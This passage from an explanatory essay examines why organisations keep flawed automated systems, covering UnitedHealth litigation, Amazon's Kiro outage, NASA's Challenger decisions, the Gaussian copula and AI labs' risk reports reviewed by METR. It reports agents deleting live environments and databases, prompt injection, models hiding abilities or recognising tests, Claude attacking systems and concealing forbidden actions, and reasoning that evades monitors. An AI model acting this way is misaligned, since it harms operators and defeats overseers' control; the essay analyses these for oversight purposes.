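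A rise in denials can also mean that reviewers are catching unjustified requests. Denials rose when UnitedHealthcare tested a different model in 2021, and according to the minutes of a meeting, the increase came from evidence that reviewers had previously missed. This explanation is less convincing for skilled nursing facilities, where UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the admission denials that patients or their doctors appealed. The figure shows that the first decisions were unreliable in the appealed cases. It does not show that nearly every denial was wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and fewer than a tenth of denials across all Medicare Advantage insurers were appealed in 2022.

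Patients and the estates of deceased patients are suing UnitedHealth for breach of contract. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, about how it evaluated and paid its care coordinators and medical directors. The company must also produce documents about its internal AI review board's oversight of the nH Predict software, but not the software's source code or data. The evaluation records are probably more useful here than the code, because they could show whether managers rewarded staff for matching the predictions. The court did not rule on whether UnitedHealth used the software to decide cover.

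In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows further scheduling orders in August and September 2026, so these dates may have changed.

### Amazon's usage target and its outages

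Amazon reportedly set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Such a target reveals little about how much developers rely on AI, because someone who asks it one question in a week counts the same as someone who gives a coding agent a week's work.

The Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, according to a summary by GeekWire. The report, which cited four people familiar with the matter, said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system, and the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that recent outages involving AI had been "small but entirely foreseeable".

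Amazon published a rebuttal blaming a misconfigured role, meaning someone had set access permissions wrongly, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or none. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

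The two accounts are compatible. Wrong permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent carried it out. If an engineer accidentally lets a colleague delete a live system, the colleague will probably ask somebody before doing it. To judge whether developers trust Kiro too much, Amazon would need to know whether the agent is more likely than a person to delete the system without asking. Amazon's point that any tool could have caused the problem does not show how often each one would.

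The newspaper also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for some customers, and more than 22,000 people reported problems (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Amazon attributed the failure to "a software code deployment". The Financial Times then obtained an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed changes made with generative AI among the causes. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

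Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, that none involved code written by AI, and that it had not introduced the senior sign-off. The newspaper had seen internal documents, but Amazon knows more about what caused each failure. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a reason to prefer user error as the explanation.

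The sign-off, if it exists, will help only when senior engineers have time to study the changes. An engineer who has approved a hundred good changes may check the next one less carefully, like the operators described earlier.

The outages do not show that the usage target did any harm. If AI assists with 80% of changes, it will be involved in about 80% of the failures that changes cause, even if it adds no risk. Amazon was also cutting jobs, including 16,000 in January 2026, which may have left fewer people to review code or repair systems. Comparing outages per thousand changes with and without AI, for changes of similar size and difficulty, would measure the risk of using AI. To measure the effect of the target, Amazon would have to introduce it in some teams before others and compare their outages.

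### AI use in staff appraisals

Some companies assess employees partly on their use of AI. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told employees in 2025 that it would add questions about AI use to performance reviews. Meta announced that it would assess employees' "AI-driven impact" from 2026. Leaderboards at some technology companies have also ranked staff by how many tokens they use, which are the fragments of text by which AI suppliers charge, or by the money spent on them.

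A spending leaderboard treats a cost as an achievement. Suppose one programmer fixes a fault with $5 worth of AI, while another spends $500 running several agents on the same fault and discards most of their output. The leaderboard ranks the second programmer higher. Meta's idea of judging impact is better in principle, but managers will find it hard to tell how much of an employee's work to credit to AI. They may fall back on usage figures because those are easy to obtain.

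Appraisals can also make staff less honest about a tool's faults. A programmer who expects a bonus for embracing AI has little reason to tell her manager that the agent wasted her afternoon. The company may then hear mostly from enthusiasts and conclude that its staff trust the tool. Managers under pressure from shareholders to show savings may not look hard for evidence that staff don't trust it.

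It can still be reasonable to require people to try a tool. Someone who gave up on an early coding agent after two bad experiences may not know how much better current ones are, and programmers have to use an agent to learn which tasks it does well. A company could require each programmer to use an agent on ten suitable tasks and record the time taken and the faults found, then let them decide whether to keep using it. Their later use would again be some evidence of whether they found it worthwhile.

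### When people who overrule a model do worse

The best argument for requiring staff to follow a model's recommendations comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), in which Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. The firms had introduced a computerised test that rated applicants green (the best), yellow or red. Managers could see the ratings but did not have to follow them.

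After the firms introduced the test, the people they hired stayed about 15% longer. This mattered because the firms had to train a replacement whenever somebody left. But managers who more often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available had employees who left sooner.

Managers might have had good reasons for these exceptions, such as an applicant's manner in an interview. To check, the study compared yellow applicants whom managers had chosen with green applicants they had passed over at first and hired later. The green applicants stayed about 8% longer. If the managers had been good at spotting strengths that the test missed, the yellow applicants should have stayed at least as long.

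This comparison is imperfect because green applicants who were still available later may have stayed longer because they had fewer other job offers. Length of employment is also only one sign of a good employee. But Hoffman and colleagues had productivity data for some of the workers and found no evidence that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for better work.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer used a data-driven tool to decide what to stock, and its merchants could override the tool's recommendations. On average, these overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

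The merchants' overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on products later in their lives. One likely reason is that the tool had less history to learn from when a product was new, while merchants might know that a car model was becoming popular and would soon need parts. A rule against all overrides would have lost the company the extra profit on growing products.

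These studies do not justify a target like the one alleged at naviHealth. Hoffman and colleagues could see how long employees stayed whether or not a manager had followed the test, and the retailer could measure profit separately from compliance with its tool. Both could therefore discover that following the model was better. At naviHealth, the alleged target was for patients' stays to match the predicted length, so meeting it could not show that the prediction was right for the patient.

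The studies also would not support Amazon's reported target, which measures whether developers use AI at all. In both studies, the people who overruled a model had already seen its recommendation, so a usage log would have recorded them as users. The retailer would gain more by limiting overrides on established products, letting merchants override the model on new ones, and continuing to compare the profits.

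## Why do organisations keep running systems whose weaknesses they know?

Organisations keep running systems they know are flawed mainly because nothing terrible has happened yet, other work depends on the system, their peers use it too, or they have nothing left to replace it with. A long run without disaster tends to make people trust a system more than they should. The other three reasons can keep a system running even when its users think it is poor.

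### How NASA grew used to damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because none has yet led to disaster. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets, had failed. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules, but the records showed that NASA had a clear decision-making structure and consistently followed it.

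The space shuttle's designers did not intend its O-rings to erode at all. When gas first damaged one, engineers tested the problem and thought they understood it, and the next launch went well. A few launches later the damage recurred. A second O-ring kept the gas in each time, and each safe return made slightly worse damage seem acceptable. NASA therefore waived its requirements for the seals and kept flying instead of redesigning the joint, as Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts.

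Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the warnings were hard to interpret at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Engineers did not expect very unusual damage to recur, and they took frequent damage as a sign that the shuttle was behaving normally. NASA also needed to keep to its schedule to secure its yearly funding. It still stopped flights for plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a thorough study of damage that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

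The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, thought much of NASA's reasoning was wrong. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* describes a flight on which gas eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but the beam was not supposed to crack, and nobody knows how far the next crack will go.

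Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines. Originally, a part could fly for half as long as two samples had run without failing, and a crack counted as a failure. After some turbine blades cracked, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which the earliest of those cracks had appeared. Later it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

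Hours before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). The company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F (2°C). The engineers had too little data to prove the danger. NASA had launched the shuttle 24 times without a disaster, but a shuttle that failed on one flight in ten would have had an 8% chance of matching that record.

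Feynman compared relying on earlier flights to playing Russian roulette. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan as writing that nobody at NASA was doing that, because analysis and successful missions had convinced engineers and managers that it was safe to fly. Feynman was right that surviving one flight proves little about the next, but Vaughan was describing what people believed. If she is right, asking insiders whether they trust a system is a poor way to discover this problem, because they will honestly say yes. Foam had been coming loose on shuttle launches for years before a piece of it fatally damaged another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. "We were comfortable with it," the shuttle programme's manager said a few days after the accident, holding up a piece of foam.

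### AI agents that fail often but mildly

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Language models do not follow instructions reliably, so he argues that other software should check their output before anything acts on it. In his account, a team skips such a check, or a human approval, as a temporary shortcut. Nothing goes wrong, the shortcut becomes the normal way of working, and people forget why the check existed. Competition and the wish to cut costs speed this up.

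Rehberger mentions agents that formatted hard drives or wiped a company's live database. He also notes that suppliers promote agents while warning customers that they might let an attacker into their systems. This is good evidence that people use agents despite known faults, but it does not show that their standards have slipped. Showing that would require comparing the checks companies make now with those they made a year or two earlier.

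Agents also fail much more often than shuttles, usually without doing much harm. A company that records its agent's mistakes can measure how common they are within weeks, and if they cost less than the agent saves, tolerating them is an ordinary business decision. But the shuttle's O-rings were also damaged often, and this did no harm until 1986. Frequent small failures are reassuring only if they are unrelated to the large failure that people fear, or if they show how likely that failure is.

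Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year and makes a $50 mistake in 2% of them, which costs $10,000 a year. It also has a 1 in 100,000 chance per task of wiping a database, which would cost $5 million. That adds an average of $500,000 a year, 50 times the cost of the small mistakes, yet in about nine years out of ten the company will see only the small ones. If the company halves the number of small mistakes, managers will probably feel that the agent has become much safer, although the main risk may not have changed.

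The analogy is strongest for deliberate attacks. Rehberger is especially worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Unlike the cold weather in NASA's case, an attacker can wait until an organisation has become careless and its agent has access to something worth stealing. A year without an attack may therefore mean only that nobody has tried. Willison (2025), in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, asked whether anyone would care about the problem before it caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

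NASA had written requirements for its seals and had to waive them formally, which left investigators a record to follow. A company that never wrote down what its agent may do without approval has no standard to compare its practice against, so its staff may not notice how much they have come to accept.

### Bankers who used a formula they distrusted

People at NASA came to believe that the shuttle was safe, but bankers used a formula called the Gaussian copula for years even though they thought it was a bad model. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) explain in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* that the copula estimates how much a pool of loans or bonds is likely to lose. Banks used it to price collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which divide a pool's losses into layers called tranches. Investors in the lowest tranche take the first losses, while those in the top tranche lose money only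 if a large part of the pool defaults. The value of a tranche therefore depends on how far borrowers tend to default together.

A simple version of the copula gives each borrower *i* a score:

*X*ᵢ = √ρ × *M* + √(1 − ρ) × *Z*ᵢ

*M* is the state of the economy, *Z*ᵢ is the borrower's own luck, and both follow a standard normal distribution. ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold gives each borrower a 5% chance of defaulting overall, and ρ is 0.3. About 2.5% of borrowers default in an average economy (*M* = 0), but about 26% default in a severe recession (*M* = −2). If ρ were zero, about 5% would default in either case.

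In a companion article, *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (2014), MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews, 29 of them with the banks' modellers, to find out why people kept using the copula. The modellers understood the formula, and some had helped to develop it. Of the eight interviewed before the financial crisis of 2007–8, five gave an opinion of the copula, and four of those opinions were negative. The sample is small, but hindsight about the crisis cannot explain their views. A smaller upset in 2005 may have influenced them.

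Their main complaint was that the model did not fit the market. If it had been right, a single value of ρ would have explained the prices of all the tranches in a CDO. No single value ever did, and traders had to use a higher value for the top tranche than for the middle ones. One modeller agreed with those who called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation".

#### Why the banks did not replace it

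Bonuses gave traders a strong reason to keep the copula. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for $100 million that is worth $95 million. If the bank can record the $5 million profit immediately, all of it counts towards this year's bonus. Otherwise the bank records $500,000 a year, and the trader will almost certainly have left before the ten years are over.

Auditors became stricter about immediate profits after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. They wanted valuations based on figures observable in the market, and in practice they accepted correlations that traders had calculated from market prices with the standard copula. They also wanted to know that the bank had hedged the deal by making other trades to protect the profit. The bank's risk controllers almost always used the copula to judge hedges, so a trader who hedged with a different model could appear reckless.

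Banks also relied on the copula in their dealings with each other. Every month a service called Totem asked trading desks to price the same imaginary CDOs and showed them the others' answers. A bank's accountants were satisfied if its prices were close to the average, and the easiest way to do that was to use the same model as everyone else. Traders also used the model to negotiate complicated deals. Two firms could agree on a correlation of 12% in the evening, then use it to calculate a fair price the next morning, after the market had moved.

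A better model could lose money while other banks still set prices with the copula. A trader with more accurate hedges might make losses for years before being proved right. Staff at J.P. Morgan had developed the version of the copula that became standard, but the bank only began valuing its own deals with it about a year later, "because everyone else did".

The copula had no adequate alternative until about 2005. Several then appeared, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank using one of them, a fairly small participant in the market. During the crisis, there were times when no correlation value would make the copula match market prices. Modellers kept the copula but stopped assuming that lenders would always recover 40% of a defaulted debt. Instead, they used a recovery rate that fell in bad times.

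The largest losses came from CDOs built on mortgage securities, not from the bankers who distrusted the copula. Citigroup alone lost $34 billion on these CDOs. Rating agencies had assessed them with related models, and many firms relied on the ratings and did little analysis of their own. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare. The bankers' distrust of the copula may have made them more careful, or they may have been dealing in safer debt. MacKenzie and Spears blame the way organisations used the models more than the formula.

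A machine learning model could become just as hard to remove from a bank. If the bank used the model's estimates to set its budgets, reserves and bonuses, it would have to change all three to replace the model, even if its loan officers had a low opinion of the model.

### Safety in numbers

J.P. Morgan had a sound business reason to use the common model, which was the best guide to tomorrow's prices because everyone used it. A lending model has no such advantage, since other banks' use of the same software doesn't make borrowers more likely to repay. Managers may still feel safer choosing what everyone else has chosen, because people will judge them less harshly if it fails.

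Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, used a mathematical model to show that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore good information of their own. In the model, two managers decide one after the other. Able managers receive useful information and less able ones receive noise, and observers judge both managers by their decisions and results. Able managers tend to receive the same information, so a second manager who chooses differently from the first may look like the one who received noise. If both make the same choice and it goes wrong, observers are more likely to think they were unlucky. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on the paper, showed that managers in this model will usually copy one another even if able managers' information is not correlated.

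Blame alone can reverse a decision. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time. When it works, the manager who adopted it gains 1 unit of pay or reputation. When it fails, he loses 12 if he was the only one to adopt it, but 3 if his peers did too. His expected payoffs are:

Alone: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3

With his peers: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6

A manager acting alone should refuse any system that fails more than 7.7% of the time (1 in 13), but one whose peers have adopted it can accept a failure rate of up to 25%, even though the system is no more reliable. If a success gains his company 1 and a failure costs it 12 regardless of what other companies do, then at a 10% failure rate the company loses 0.3 on average while he gains 0.6.

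Nobody in this example would want to go first, so adoption has to start with someone who is more optimistic or has less to lose. A manager who believed the failure rate was 5% would expect to gain 0.35 even alone. Once a few such people have adopted the system, others have a reason to follow. If the loss from a failure falls steadily from 12 to 3 as the share of peers using the system rises from none to all, adoption becomes worthwhile when a third of them use it. If the share then fell from 40% to 30%, a manager who had been comfortable with the system would have a reason to drop it, although it was no worse than before.

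Calculations like these show that copying can be rational for a manager, but they don't measure how common it is. Managers also copy one another for better reasons, such as that another company has tested the system or that it is easier to hire people who already know it. A manager who copies mainly to avoid blame will adopt the system even when he has good evidence of his own against it. Researchers could look for such cases by comparing companies' private test results with what they then bought.

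### When there is nothing to go back to

An organisation may also keep a system because it can no longer manage without it. NASA saved money by handing more work to contractors and moving many of its own technical experts to desk jobs overseeing them. Vaughan reports that the Challenger commission found this had weakened NASA's expertise. An organisation in that position depends on outsiders to run the system and to judge whether it is safe.

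MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet* describes similar problems in government. Public bodies often lack the staff to test the AI they buy, and some have given a supplier all their data, keeping none back for testing. In 2014 British immigration rules required some foreigners to pass an English test, which used voice recognition to detect cheating. The government did not understand how often the system was wrong, and undertrained staff checked the recordings it flagged. According to MITRE, the government cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error.

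Alternatives can also disappear because people stop paying for them. Before the financial crisis, the traditional buyers of risky mortgage securities carefully examined the underlying loans. Demand from CDOs displaced these buyers, as MacKenzie and Spears note, and the CDOs' creators mainly wanted good ratings. A bank that later doubted the ratings could not simply ask the careful buyers what they would pay.

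Suppose a bank replaces its underwriters with a lending model and saves £3 million a year. Three years later it finds that the model's bad loans cost £5 million a year more than the underwriters' would have. Switching back would save the bank £2 million a year, but hiring and training new underwriters would cost £6 million, which would take three years to recover. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's results may prefer to keep the model.

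#### Intellectual debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts in software that someone will have to fix later. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2019) extends the idea to people who accept a machine's answers without looking for the theory behind them. They lack an explanation that they may need when the answers stop being right. According to an extract from the essay on The Living Library, people sometimes find the explanation soon, but the gap can also grow for decades.

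The debt may do little harm while people use one system for a familiar purpose, as doctors did with aspirin. Zittrain worries more about large numbers of systems that affect one another. A bank with ten models has 45 pairs that might interact, and one with 60 has 1,770, not counting larger groups. According to MITRE's summary of his argument, running all the necessary tests eventually becomes impossible.

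The comparison with debt is imperfect because borrowers normally know how much they owe and when it is due, whereas an organisation may not discover what it doesn't understand about a system until something goes wrong. By then, the people who built the system may have left.

Recent surveys suggest that some companies are becoming dependent on AI agents, though the surveys do not measure dependence directly. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages, while 56% could not measure the quality of their agents' output. Staff who leave diagnosis to an agent get less practice at it, and if they cannot measure the quality of the agent's work, they will not know whether they would have done better. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports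 that 21% of companies could not stop an agent's excessive spending as it happened.

Companies do take some precautions. The median company in the survey Plumb describes ran three platforms for coordinating agents, partly because companies did not fully trust any one supplier. Using several platforms makes it easier to leave a supplier, but not to stop using agents. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy some software because they could build it with AI coding tools. These organisations will rely less on software suppliers, but they may need the same AI tools to maintain code that none of their staff wrote.

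### Companies that have given agents less freedom

Organisations sometimes pull back from systems they have doubts about. In July and August 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked companies whether they let AI agents change their live systems after passing automated tests, without a person's approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a large fall in the share that allowed this or planned to within a year.

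| Respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some unreviewed changes, or plan to within a year | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among people with the final say on buying AI | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

Of the August survey's 140 respondents, 16% worked in organisations without autonomous agents, so the 56% figure is based on about 118 people. The fall from 75% in July would be statistically significant if July's survey had more than about 35 respondents from organisations with autonomous agents. VentureBeat says the rise in the share keeping human approval was significant.

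Differences between the respondents are a bigger concern than chance. The two surveys did not follow the same companies over time, but reached separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who had chosen to take part. The share of respondents with the final say on buying AI rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. This rise cannot explain the fall, because these buyers were more willing than others to allow unreviewed changes. If the attitudes of buyers and non-buyers had stayed the same, the larger share of buyers would have raised the overall figure to about 77%. But the groups may have differed in other ways, such as industry or experience with agents.

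A 19-point fall in one month is also surprisingly fast for company policy. It is more believable if most of the change was in plans, which managers can drop without altering anything already in use. In August, 32% of the organisations with agents allowed some unreviewed changes, only in low-risk cases, and another 24% were working towards this.

The surveys do not show why companies became more cautious, but customer-facing failures may be one reason. Among respondents whose organisations tested agents before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year. These failures are visible and embarrassing, whereas operators tend to miss silent mistakes.

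PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) also found that companies were using AI more widely but trusting it less to act alone. All of the wholesale firms it surveyed, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms let agents look up information but not take actions. These companies were much more cautious than VentureBeat's respondents, who are probably more interested in new technology than the average manager.

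Meanwhile, the use of agents has kept growing, at least in large organisations. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the share of respondents who said they were scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% at smaller organisations. A company can use more agents while allowing each to do less. It can easily withdraw permissions as long as it still has people who can review the work.

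Those people may soon have more to review. In August, 30% of VentureBeat's respondents expected human review to be their fastest-growing area of reliability spending, almost the same as July's 31%. If companies require human approval for more changes without adding reviewers, each reviewer will have less time to check each change for problems.

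## How do AI laboratories justify releasing models they do not fully understand?

AI laboratories justify releasing a model mostly by testing what it can do, watching how it behaves and putting safeguards around it, then arguing that serious harm is unlikely. They do not claim to understand fully how it works. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and said outsiders were right to be concerned.

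AI laboratories do not fully understand their models because the models are so large and complex. Secrecy and a lack of technical skill explain much of the opacity at banks and hospitals, but not at the laboratories, which built the models and employ many of the people best qualified to study them.

AI laboratories also admit that they cannot guarantee what a model will try to do. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025), who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. His colleague Sam Marks said publicly in September 2026 that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

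### The argument that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out one laboratory's reasoning as a series of numbered claims. Its section on misalignment deals mainly with two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Much simplified, the argument runs as follows:

1. Limited ability: tests suggest that the model is not very good at the things a catastrophe would require, such as doing serious harm without anyone noticing.
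2. Good behaviour: the model has behaved well enough, in tests and in use, that it is unlikely to attempt serious harm.
3. Safeguards: if it did attempt serious harm, monitoring and restrictions on its access would probably stop it.
4. The risk of a catastrophe is therefore low.

This argument can hold even if one part fails, because a model is safe if it either cannot do serious harm or is well aligned.

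Laboratories most need to understand a model's workings when they claim that it will behave well. Their evidence comes from tests, but the claim covers situations nobody has tried, some with much more at stake. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 5% chance that its model would behave well in tests but badly when the stakes are real. If such a model would pass the tests 90% of the time and a well-aligned one would always pass, a pass lowers the chance only to 4.5%. Repeating similar tests barely helps, because a model that passes one for the wrong reason will usually pass the others too. Someone who could follow the model's reasoning might be able to tell whether it was well-aligned or only behaved well in tests.

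Laboratories can check the other claims from outside more easily. They can measure ability by setting hard tasks, provided the model does not perform below its true level, and they can test a safeguard by staging the behaviour it should catch. The limitations Anthropic lists for its argument include the possibility that the models have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

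Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of behaviour. But Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If it has, this is another example of Goodhart's law. Cotra adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

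Anthropic's confidence also depends on how it combines its evidence. It rates severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect as "very unlikely", based on four claims about its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Each claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If all four depend on models behaving well while people watch, they could all be wrong for the same reason, and together they would be little stronger than one.

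Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had detected. Its case for release therefore depends heavily on the model not being misaligned.

### METR's review of the argument

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

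They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company left out of the public version gave them the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

These judgements are compatible. A doctor may think that a patient is probably healthy because they are young, and also think that their scan could not have found a tumour. But people who hear only that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion may assume that it also endorsed the company's reasons.

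Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage. It redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments.

### Why limited ability is a weakening defence

An argument that relies on a model's limits gets weaker as the model improves. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited abilities. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according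 to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog.

The table uses invented figures to illustrate the problem. The overall chance of a catastrophe is the product of the three chances above it.

| | Limited model | More capable model | More capable model that is also harder to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it could cause a catastrophe | 2% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that it would try | 5% | 5% | 5% |
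| Chance that safeguards would fail | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Overall chance | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 50 |

The more capable model is 40 times as dangerous as the limited one, although it is no more likely to attempt harm. To bring the risk back down, the laboratory would have to cut the other two chances sharply, for example to 0.5% for an attempt and 5% for a failure of the safeguards. It would then need evidence that it had succeeded, and good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that the chance of an attempt is as low as 0.5%. The risk in the last column is higher still because greater ability can also weaken the safeguards.

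Ability is also becoming harder to measure. When models pass nearly all of a test, testers call it saturated, and it can no longer be used to measure how much more they can do. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model came out in June 2026. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on a more open-ended task, and Anthropic had supplied a small amount of further evidence.

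When tests can no longer measure what a model can do, laboratories rely on staff opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic assessed whether its models could automate AI research, which might speed up progress faster than safety work could follow. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because its models had saturated most of the relevant tests. METR found that this did not adequately support the company's conclusion. People who work with a model every day may well notice weaknesses that tests miss, but the sample was small and the respondents were judging their own employer's models.

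By November METR's agreement had become more qualified. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than for its October review, but it could publish less of what it learned. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is sensible, and trading firms give a similar one for hiding their strategies. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that, by METR's own account,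 often had several plausible readings.

### What tools for looking inside a model can support

Interpretability researchers try to find out how models work. Amodei compared the goal to an extremely accurate MRI scan of a model, and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027. His company, Anthropic, has since become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to achieve, and announces that the company's interpretability team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

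Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes its move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular safety problems and measuring whether the solutions work.

One reason for Anthropic's change is that its existing way of monitoring models may stop working. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the important reasoning appears in the text. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

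The alternative is to inspect a model's activations, the numbers that its units pass to one another as it works. Anthropic's researchers have made progress in translating activations into text, and the company already uses monitors based on such tools. These tools can also help investigators, who have needed to find out why Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Its activations are a natural place to look.

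However, Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. Suppose a tool would detect 60% of models with a hidden fault and never raised a false alarm. A detection would prove that a model had the fault, but if the probability of a fault was 5% before the test, a clean result would lower it only to about 2%. A translation into fluent English could also be plausible without being faithful, like the Shapley values that were identical for two quite different lending models. Interpretability can therefore add to the evidence that a model is well aligned, but it is not yet sufficient on its own.

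### Laboratories that rely on their own models

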